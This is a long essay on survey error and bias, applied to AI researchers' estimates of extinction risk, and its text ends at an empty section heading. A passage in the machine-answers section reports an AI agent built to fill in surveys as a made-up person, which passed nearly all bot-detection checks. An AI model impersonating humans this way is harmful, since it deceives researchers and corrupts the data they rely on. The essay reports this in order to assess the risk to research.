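In 1997, the public-health researcher David Hemenway argued that a few mistaken answers could greatly inflate survey estimates of how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz had estimated 2.5 million such uses a year from a telephone survey of 4,997 adults. The government's crime victimisation survey, which covers nearly 100,000 people, implied about 116,000. The higher figure equals about 1.3% of adults at the time, so about sixty mistaken answers in the telephone survey could account for the whole difference.

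Some of the gap arises instead because the government's interviewers ask about self-defence only if a person has first reported a crime. When other researchers put both sets of questions to the same 3,006 people, the government's version produced a third as many reports. The National Research Council's *Firearms and Violence* (2005) also questions whether the errors run in the direction Hemenway supposed. People may hide a use of a gun that they fear was illegal, and arrestees who lie about drugs mostly deny using them. The council's committee knew of no factual basis for settling the matter. Still, concealment would have to be extreme to cancel the false reports. If 1% of the 990 people in the example invent an incident, 99% of the 10 real cases would have to stay hidden.

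Honest mistakes can do the same damage. *Do Non Citizens Vote in US Elections* (Richman, Chattha and Earnest, 2014) used an American election survey with 32,800 respondents in 2008 and 55,400 in 2010 to study voting by non-citizens. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, who run that survey, objected in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*. They imagine a sample of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which 0.1% of the citizens tick the wrong citizenship box. That puts 19 citizens among the apparent non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote and no non-citizens do, about 13 of these 519 people will have voted, and an analyst will wrongly conclude that 2.5% of non-citizens vote.

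The survey team could test this explanation because it had asked some of the same people about their citizenship in both 2010 and 2012. Twenty people had called themselves citizens in 2010 and non-citizens in 2012, and three of them had voted in 2010. Among the 85 who said both times that they were not citizens, the records showed no 2010 voters. This result undermines the original estimate, but 85 people are too few to establish Ansolabehere and colleagues' conclusion that the likely rate of non-citizen voting is zero. Even if 3% of non-citizens voted, a sample of that size would contain no voters about 8% of the time. In a reply, *Learning from Small Subsamples without Cherry Picking*, Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2016) maintain that several ways of correcting for response error, including repeated questions, still leave significant evidence that some non-citizens voted.

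### People who answer for the money

Many online polls are "opt-in", meaning that people sign themselves up and collect a small reward for each survey. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several written answers unrelated to the questions, or approved of everything. In the opt-in samples, 4% to 7% of respondents were bogus, compared with 1% in two panels that recruited people by post from randomly chosen home addresses.

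The bogus respondents tended to answer positively rather than at random. Of these respondents, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of Barack Obama's health care law. Some seemed to think they were reviewing a product. They did little harm on an ordinary question. Removing them cut the share who thought the country was headed in the right direction by two percentage points in the opt-in panels.

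Rare characteristics are another matter. In 2022 researchers asked an opt-in sample whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, according to Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*. Twelve per cent of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who claimed to be Hispanic and 2% of everyone else. The true figure rounds to zero. (Young and Hispanic respondents aren't less honest. People who want to qualify for as many paid surveys as possible may claim to belong to groups that pollsters are looking for.)

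In December 2023, a widely reported opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a panel recruited by post the same question, 3% agreed. Under the contamination model, if 3% is the accurate figure and every bogus respondent agreed, then bogus respondents made up about 17.5% of those who said they were under 30. If some of them disagreed, the share was higher.

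### The lizardman constant

In 2013 an American polling firm asked voters whether shape-shifting reptilian people controlled the world, and 4% said yes. The Washington Times (2013) reported a sample of 1,247 registered voters, so about 50 people gave that answer. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubted that they meant it. In *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* (2013), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, he guessed that some had pressed the wrong key, some had gone along with a serious-sounding pollster, and others had resented the call or thought the answer funny. "Lizardman's constant" became a label for the share of people who will agree to anything.

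As a remedy, Alexander proposed that pollsters add a claim that nobody believes, such as that Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtract the share who agree with it from the results of the other questions. In the model, *m* is zero for the absurd claim, so the share who endorse it equals ε*q*. Subtracting that share from another result makes sense only if unreliable respondents are as likely to say yes to one question as to the other.

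This can fail badly, as in a New Zealand survey described in *Conspiracy theories* (Williams 2026). The survey asked 810 people whether the Canadian military was secretly breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons, and 7.2% said this was probably or definitely true. At the end, 8.3% admitted that they had given joking or otherwise insincere answers. In total, 13.3% endorsed the raccoon theory, admitted insincerity, or both. In the full sample, 6.5% endorsed the theory that 5G phone networks were spreading coronavirus and governments were hiding it. Subtracting the raccoon figure from this would give a negative estimate, whereas excluding the suspect 13.3% of respondents gives 2.7%. These numbers imply that about 54% of the suspect respondents endorsed the raccoon theory and about 31% endorsed the 5G theory, so *q* differed a great deal between two questions in the same survey.

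The share of careless or insincere answers is not 4% in every survey. StatsChat's *Difficulties in interpreting rare responses in surveys* (2013) describes a large American study of young people in which 45 of the 5,340 women who reported a pregnancy, or 0.8%, also reported that they had been virgins at the time. Among supposedly Hispanic respondents to the submarine question, the rate was thirty times as high. The rate depends on who is answering, what they gain by it, and how tempting the absurd answer is, so anyone who wants to estimate ε for a particular survey has to measure it in that survey.

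### What the checks catch and what they miss

The usual attention check is an instruction to choose a particular answer. Kennedy and colleagues asked respondents to pick "Silver", and 84% of the bogus respondents did. Of the bogus respondents, 87% passed another 2020 check, for people who finish too fast. Attention checks detect inattention, but people who answer surveys for a living have good reason to read the instructions, and these respondents were attentive enough to pass even though their answers were insincere.

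Implausible items work better because some people say "yes" to them, thinking it will qualify them for more questions. In the latest large test, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) surveyed 11,114 American adults just after the 2024 election. It asked whether they used a social network that didn't exist, received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, had visited the International Space Station, or had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. Between 6% and 10% said yes to each question, and 18% said yes to at least one. Even the most effective question, used alone, would have missed nearly half of the people the four caught together.

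Mercer compared these trap questions with a commercial service that screens people before a survey begins, and with matching respondents' names and addresses to a file of registered voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening service | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
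| Average advantage of an answer from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Checking people's identity made the data worse. Half of the sample declined to give a name and address, and most of those who declined were sincere people who wanted privacy. Some bogus respondents passed the check, perhaps by giving someone else's details.

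Removing the bogus respondents also made the survey's estimate of the 2024 election result less accurate. Trump had won by about two points. The sincere respondents leaned too far towards Harris, but the bogus ones tended to say that they had voted for Trump, which nearly cancelled the error. Removing bad answers can therefore expose another error that they were offsetting. In an earlier study of the 2020 election, bogus respondents had favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points, so Mercer suspects that many simply name the winner.

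Asking people whether they were sincere is easy, but it misses most of the jokers. In the New Zealand survey, only about three in ten of those who endorsed the raccoon army also admitted to insincerity. Contradictions are another useful clue. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who agreed both that COVID-19 was a myth and that 5G networks spread the virus had shown one of the other signs of joking. Repeating a question, as the election survey did with citizenship, catches random slips but misses people who misunderstand the question the same way twice or keep to a false story. It can also wrongly flag someone whose situation or opinion has changed.

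### Answers written by machines

Most of these checks are designed to catch humans who are bored, greedy or playful. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent built to fill in surveys as a consistent, made-up person. It passed 99.8% of the instruction tests, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines. Westwood concludes that a coherent answer is no longer evidence that a human gave it.

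An agent can evade the checks, but that doesn't show how many agents are answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) think that Westwood and later writers overstate the danger and treat separate risks as one. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Human fraud also remains common. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman found people trading tips on how to get into paid surveys, and showed that many apparent bots were people in other countries with poor English. A real participant can also paste the question into a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with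 an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using a chatbot.

For a survey of experts, the middle case is probably the more worrying one. A researcher who is short of time might ask a chatbot for the probability of human extinction and enter whatever it gives. The answer would probably be moderate and conventional, so nobody would spot it as an outlier. A hundred such answers from the same model would be nearly the same opinion repeated, which would make the field look more united than it is. Later surveys are more exposed to chatbot answers than the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which took place before agents that could fill in web forms were widely available, though its participants could already have consulted a chatbot.

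### What contamination could have done to the 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 1,321 answers to the survey's no-deadline question about AI advances had a mean of 16.2%. Suppose 4% of the respondents, or about 53 people, had insincerely answered 100%. Solving the contamination formula for the sound mean gives

*m* = (16.2% − 4% × 100%) ÷ 0.96 = 12.7%

For the mean of the sound answers to be 5%, about 12% of respondents, or 156 people, would have to have done the same. If insincere respondents had typed 50% instead, they would have to make up a quarter of the sample. The table gives that mean under other assumptions.

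| Share of insincere answers | All were 100% | All were 50% | All were 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.4% |
| 4% | 12.7% | 14.8% | 16.9% |
| 10% | 6.9% | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| 12% | 4.8% | 11.6% | 18.4% |

The figures for answers of 100% are worst cases, since they require that many people to have actually entered 100%. Even then, a lizardman rate of 4% can't explain away the survey's mean of 16.2%, because it would account for only 4 percentage points. The same rate would ruin a survey whose sound respondents averaged 0.01%, because it would push the mean above 4%.

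Insincerity can also lower a result. A researcher who finds the subject silly might type 0% in protest while privately thinking the risk is 2%. Such zeros affect the mean less than insincere answers of 100% do, because 0% is 16 points from the mean and 100% is 84 points away. Sincere zeros are hard to tell from insincere ones. AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, suspects that many people who entered 0% or 1% meant a tiny fraction of a percent. As AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ*, replacing these entries with the intended fractions would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

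### How far the median can move

The table requires a guess about what the unreliable respondents said. For the median we can do without one. Sort 1,000 answers from lowest to highest and suppose that 100 of them are unreliable, without knowing which. If all 100 are at the top, the sound answers are the lowest 900, and their median is at about the 450th place. If all 100 are at the bottom, the sound answers run from the 101st place to the 1,000th, and their median is at about the 550th. Any other arrangement puts it somewhere between. In general, the sound median lies between two quantiles of the observed answers (the *x* quantile is the value that a fraction *x* of the answers do not exceed):

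(1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1995. Unlike any fixed correction to the mean, these bounds hold no matter how extreme the unreliable answers are.

If 10% of the answers are unreliable, the median of the rest lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of all answers. In the 2023 survey, the 45th percentile of the answers to the three extinction questions taken together was still 5%. AI Impacts calculated this figure to address a different worry, that unconcerned people had dropped out. So even if one respondent in ten had exaggerated, the median of the other answers would be no lower than 5%.

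It takes less contamination to shift the upper bound than the lower bound. On the no-deadline question, 47% of the answers were 10% or more, so a contamination share above 6% puts the upper bound at 10% or higher. Insincere low answers could then have pulled the median down from 10% among sound answers to the published 5%. Because people favor round numbers, the bounds tend to stay the same as the contamination share rises, then jump.

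Even if half of the answers were unreliable, the median of the reliable ones would have to lie between the 25th and 75th percentiles of all the answers. Those percentiles are 19 percentage points apart, which is a wide range but still excludes most of the scale.

Unreliable answers needn't be extreme, either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks 1% would sound overconfident, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The friend is attentive and sincere and would pass every check described above. If many AI researchers arrived at 5% this way, their answers would fall at the survey's median and make it look more reliable than it is. If 30% of answers were like this,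 the bounds would widen to the 35th and 65th percentiles.

### Do these rates apply to invited specialists?

Most of the high rates of bogus answers come from surveys that strangers could join for money. There is less opportunity for fraud when a survey's organizers choose whom to ask. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, the survey methodologist Courtney Kennedy estimates that someone with five automated accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, but about $22 a month by cheating as a member of Pew's own panel. AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers and offered them $50. These researchers didn't need to pretend to be someone else to qualify, and they couldn't earn a living from the survey.

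The 1% that Kennedy and colleagues found in panels recruited by post is therefore a better starting guess for the AI survey than 4% or 18%. At 1%, the worst case in the table lowers the mean from 16.2% to 15.4%. But in those panels ordinary Americans answered questions about politics, and the study's definition of a bogus respondent would not have included a researcher who rushed through a difficult question about extinction.

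Specialists may also have a motive to answer insincerely that the general public lacks. They know that journalists and politicians will quote the results, and some care how those results come out. Alexander's 2013 post describes a possible example, in which a psychologist invited readers of climate blogs to take a survey about conspiracy theories. Most of the blogs that passed on the link accepted the science of global warming. A couple of apparent sceptics chose the most extreme answer to every question, and Alexander thought they were probably opponents posing as sceptics to make sceptics look foolish. The link was open to anyone, and nobody proved who had filled in the survey. Money was not the motive, though, so limiting the reward would not have helped.

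AI Impacts has some evidence that its respondents took part properly. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the survey reached the final page. The team also had test subjects think aloud while answering, to check whether they understood the questions. The high completion rate shows that few people quit partway, but someone who clicked through carelessly to collect $50 would also reach the final page. The surplus of 0% and 100% answers about research inputs suggests that some respondents still misunderstood those questions.

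AI Impacts lists many precautions against bias, but no trap questions. The survey does come close to repeating a question, because nearly every participant answered both the general question about "extremely bad" outcomes and one of the three more direct ones. These questions differ slightly, so modest differences between a participant's answers wouldn't be suspicious. But someone who entered 0% for one and 90% for the other was probably careless or confused, and the share of such pairs would give a rough lower limit for ε among AI researchers.

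## Would other experts, or another wording, have given a different number?

Nonresponse is harder to check for than careless answers, because people who ignore a survey leave no answers to examine. For every AI researcher who took part in the 2023 survey, between five and six others did not. If those people think differently from the ones who answered, the published figures suffer from nonresponse bias. The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In one experiment, a new format cut the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of about 750,000.

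### Who answered the 2023 survey

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions about AI risk from influencing who took part. Its staff offered $50, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and sent several reminders. In the 2022 round, they varied the logos and affiliations in the invitation, including those of institutes known for worrying about AI, and saw no systematic effect. The 2023 response rate of 15% is not unusually low for a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it suggested about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

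Few people left the survey because of its questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, but they saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Nearly everyone who answered any question reached the end. Most of the selection therefore happened before people had read anything about extinction.

AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who hadn't responded. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and thought extinction or disempowerment more likely, so a fuller response from them would have slightly raised the survey's overall estimate.

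The most informative check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because it alarms them, so worried enthusiasts can't be the source of the 5%. But the check doesn't account for sceptics who deleted the invitation. It is also a little unsettling that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same figure as those who had.

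### The people who said no

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day be able to outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

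Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because strangers were asking her for more work. Mitchell suspects that such surveys mostly reach junior people, who get less email, and people who want to be heard. The absence of busy people distorts the result only if they see the risk differently from others. Mitchell also told Scientific American that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Even a perfect response rate wouldn't fix that, because people who publish only at those conferences were never invited.

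Dietterich's objection to assuming that a particular machine will be built applies to the survey's general question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The more direct questions were about "future AI advances" and didn't make that assumption, and the median answer was also 5%.

A refusal like Dietterich's matters more, because it removes a sceptic from the sample. Nobody knows how common such refusals are. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Only twelve replied, out of tens of thousands, and two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. AI Impacts mentions 10% of nonrespondents as a rough figure for such objectors, but thinks it is probably too high. If the figure is right, objectors make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have answered 0%, and the remaining nonrespondents resemble the respondents,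 the median for everyone invited would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which is still 5%.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

That calculation assumes a lot about people who said nothing. To see what the data can establish without any such assumption, suppose that 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. (The real share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.) With a response rate of 15%, these people are 6% of those invited. If none of the other 85% agree with them, the share in the whole group is 6%. If all of them do, it is 91%. In general, with a response rate *r* and a share *p* among respondents, the share in the whole group lies between

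*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between these limits is 1 − *r*, or 85 percentage points here, and inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it. The true median could be any number from 0% to 100%, because more than half of the answers are missing.

Neither extreme is believable. For the share to be 6%, every invited researcher with a high estimate must have responded, along with fewer than one in ten of the others. It is more useful to ask how much keener one side would have to be. If people with high estimates are *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else, the odds of meeting one among the respondents are *k* times the odds in the whole group. Dividing by *k* undoes the distortion:

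| Researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are | Their response rate | Response rate of the others | Their true share of all those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as likely to respond | 10.5% | 21% | 57% |
| equally likely | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| twice as likely | 24% | 12% | 25% |
| three times as likely | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| five times as likely | 51% | 10% | 12% |

Worried researchers are probably not three or five times as likely as unworried ones to respond to an invitation that never mentions risk. A twofold difference is harder to rule out, but even then a quarter of the field would put the risk at 10% or more. The organisers could test this by paying a random subset of people much more than $50, as AI Impacts suggests. If the extra money brought in many more respondents and they gave lower estimates, the published figures would be too high.

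### Groups chosen in other ways

The makeup of a sample can differ much more than this when people join because of the subject. Four groups have given these medians:

| Group | How people came to take part | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Published at one of six AI venues and accepted an invitation | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI within 100 years | 5% |
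| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Joined a contest lasting months | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Attended a summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Came to a talk about a book that predicts extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, with no deadline | 40–60% |

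Each group answered a different question, so the table can't separate the effect of who was asked from the effect of wording. The tournament's AI experts gave a lower median than the AI researchers did, even though about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, which might suggest they would give high estimates. The tournament's median was probably lower in part because its question left out disempowerment.

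The safety leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers. These ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median AI researcher's answer in 2023. The organisers caution that the sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve their attention. People rarely build a career on preventing something they consider almost impossible, so the 25% largely reflects who works in the field. The safety leaders also disagreed a lot, even though they read the same arguments and attend the same meetings. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%.

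Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a forecasting survey that asked something close to the 2023 survey's general question. Three-quarters of the participants, whom Epoch AI, a research organisation, loosely describes as junior AI professionals, gave a more than 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. In the 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least 10%. For selection alone to explain the difference, worried people would have to be about five times as likely as others to end up in the forecasting sample. That seems quite possible when people sign up to forecast AI for pleasure.

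The effect of selection is easiest to see when different groups respond to the same wording. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023, as did roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, before the talk began. AI advanced a good deal between the two Harvard surveys, but two years of progress seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than fifty points.

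The audience's answers also changed over the course of the event, which consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Soares is also one of the two people who ran the study, and some in the audience may have felt expected to give a higher number, though the poll was anonymous.

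An expert's profession seems to matter less than how concerned they already were. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that the tournament's organisers started in June 2025, includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and AI policy specialists. The organisers compared these groups' answers to questions about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Swapping economists for computer scientists would apparently not have changed the panel's answers much. But with roughly 70 to 120 people in each group, the organisers could have missed modest differences, and the result may not hold for forecasts of catastrophe.

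But the choice of experts can change the result when one of the groups consists of safety researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. Participants rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, so their average is rough. An even mix of academics and safety researchers would have averaged 2.42, and a reader would have concluded that AI experts reject the statement. The actual sample averaged 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement.

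### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

Some researchers think nobody should ask for a probability at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its predictions reveal little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In the summer of 2024 they sent their own survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers online. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

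Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job loss. Another 4% named the difficulty of aligning AI with human values or controlling it, which many people would consider a related worry. Karanam, writing for the same team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the survey suggests that AI researchers are not concerned about this threat.

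The 3% and the 2023 survey's median of 5% can both be accurate. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, because misinformation is already here. The median is also compatible with another of O'Donovan and colleagues' findings, that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Someone may expect enormous benefits with a probability of 95% and a disaster with a probability of 5%, and consider that a good bet.

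The 2023 survey's published answers are spread across most of the scale, which also weakens the objection about hidden variety. That variety is hidden when people quote only the median. An open question does have an advantage, since respondents can raise a concern that the organisers never thought of.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is more exposed to nonresponse than the one they criticise. They offered no payment and report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%. Both figures are defensible. The higher one counts all 7,595 people who opened the survey, and the lower one is close to the share who finished it and ticked the consent box, the 4,260 people covered by the analysis. Without assumptions about the people who didn't write an answer, the share of all invited researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%.

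When a survey asks experts whether they agree with different statements, a campaigner and an industry lobbyist can each quote it truthfully and get opposite headlines. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both, which is consistent, since a person can take a danger seriously and still think public discussion exaggerates it.

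Answers to policy questions are even further from a probability, and the share of researchers who want a slowdown can't be converted into an estimate of the danger. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Field's sample, about half had said that people should build AI better than the best human scientists "eventually, but not soon" or never. One researcher might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, and another because of unemployment. A third might put the risk of extinction at 20% but oppose a slowdown as unworkable.

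### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. When the organisers asked for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. In another version, they first listed the odds of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median was then about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

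The experiment changed the answer format and added a list of examples at the same time. A box for a percentage encourages whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. The "1 in X" format makes tiny probabilities easy to write. But the examples also work as anchors, numbers that people start from and adjust too little. Someone who has just read about lightning may conclude that the organisers regard extinction as the same sort of event. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have needed a version with the new format and no examples.

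Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, replies for AI Impacts that this is unlikely to have distorted the researchers' 5%. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers are unlikely to be failed attempts to write a tiny number. As far as Grace knows, such an extreme effect has appeared only once. If careful thought about small probabilities lowered estimates this much, one would expect people who have thought a lot about AI to give much lower numbers than others, but in the survey their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

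This is a good answer to the claim that respondents have a tiny number in mind and write it down wrong. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that many people have no number in mind until someone asks, and then give one that fits the response format. If so, the question produced both the 5% and the 1 in 15 million. The evidence from people who have thought a lot about the danger also has a weakness, because those who find it plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it.

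Wording affects AI researchers' forecasts a good deal, even though they work with numbers for a living. In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences in who answered each question can't explain the 69-year gap.

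The lower figure from the public survey, 1 in 15 million, is not obviously more sensible, even though the people who gave it had been reminded what small risks look like. The superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimates in the tournament, put extinction through natural pathogens alone at 0.0018%, or about 1 in 55,000, which is some 270 times the public's figure for all causes together. Researchers could learn which format works better by using both for rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or aircraft accidents, and seeing which answers are more accurate, though this would only test the formats on events that people can count.

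### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Most people who estimate a risk choose one of a few round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, which can make a small difference of opinion look large. In the 2023 survey, the share of people who gave 10% or more was only four percentage points higher for losing control of AI than for AI advances in general, but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, the next round number. The means differed by about a fifth, which gives a fairer idea of how much the wording mattered.

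The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed that many people who write "50%" mean that they have no idea. An analyst who takes that answer literally records a firm belief that extinction is as likely as not. These sincere answers raise the mean of a survey just as insincere answers of 50% would.

The Harvard poll may have encouraged this reading. Its organisers replaced the blank box of the 2023 survey with seven bands, and labelled the one from 40% to 60% "roughly a coin flip". The median answer before the talk fell in that band, and only 17% of the audience said they were very or completely confident in their estimate. We can't tell how many people who chose the band meant "even odds" rather than "who knows". The bands could also have anchored people's answers. Only one of the seven was below 5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to tick the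 same box, at the end of the scale, as someone who thought it was 4%. People unsure of their opinion often avoid the ends of a scale and choose an answer near the middle.

### What the question counts and what it assumes

The direct questions in the 2023 survey combined human extinction with similarly severe disempowerment, but headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low. Some respondents commented that they had other disasters in mind, and AI Impacts has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about outcomes other than extinction.

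Another wording could have given a very different number. At the 2026 summit, one attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which this person did not necessarily consider a bad future. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. These two people could have had the same expectations about the future and given very different answers. In the discussion of the results, a safety researcher gave about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and mostly accepted a colleague's estimate that about a quarter of such takeovers would lead to extinction. That makes the risk of extinction about 9%, so reporting the 35% as the risk of extinction would overstate it by a factor of four.

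An assumption in the question can change an estimate as much as the choice of outcome can. Respondents to the Harvard poll had to suppose that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expects governments to step in before anything terrible happens could therefore give 60% in that poll and 5% in the 2023 survey without changing their mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high assuming rapid AI progress as assuming slow progress. The same change raised the experts' forecast for losses from cybercrime in 2031 by only about 52%. Because the effect varies so much between questions, no standard correction can convert a conditional estimate into an unconditional one. The reader needs to know how likely the expert thinks the condition is, and what estimate the expert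 would give if it did not hold.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Even the people who write a survey question can lose track of what it asked. In its first round, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant but has not transformed anything. The organisers first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

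The experts had not given those probabilities. The organisers had asked each of them what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The organisers plan to let the panel decide because nobody will be able to measure objectively which description came true. A world that fulfils only half of the rapid description might still resemble it more than the other two, so a vote for "rapid" doesn't mean that the cancer cures have arrived. A forecast of the percentage of panellists who will choose a scenario is also different from the probability that it happens.

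Two experts could both expect an average vote of 23% for "rapid" but disagree about how likely most panellists are to choose it. One is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so this expert sees no chance that most will. The other sees a 23% chance that AI will have advanced so dramatically that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that no one does. If the second expert had given the most likely result instead of the average, the answer would have been 0%. The published averages don't show which kind of expert was on the panel, so no one can recover these probabilities from them.

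Readers noticed the mistake in November 2025, and titotal, the blogger who gave the Yellowstone example, published a full account. The organisers corrected both the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary below the announcement still gives 23% as the chance of rapid progress.

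## Do experts have reasons to exaggerate or to play down a danger?

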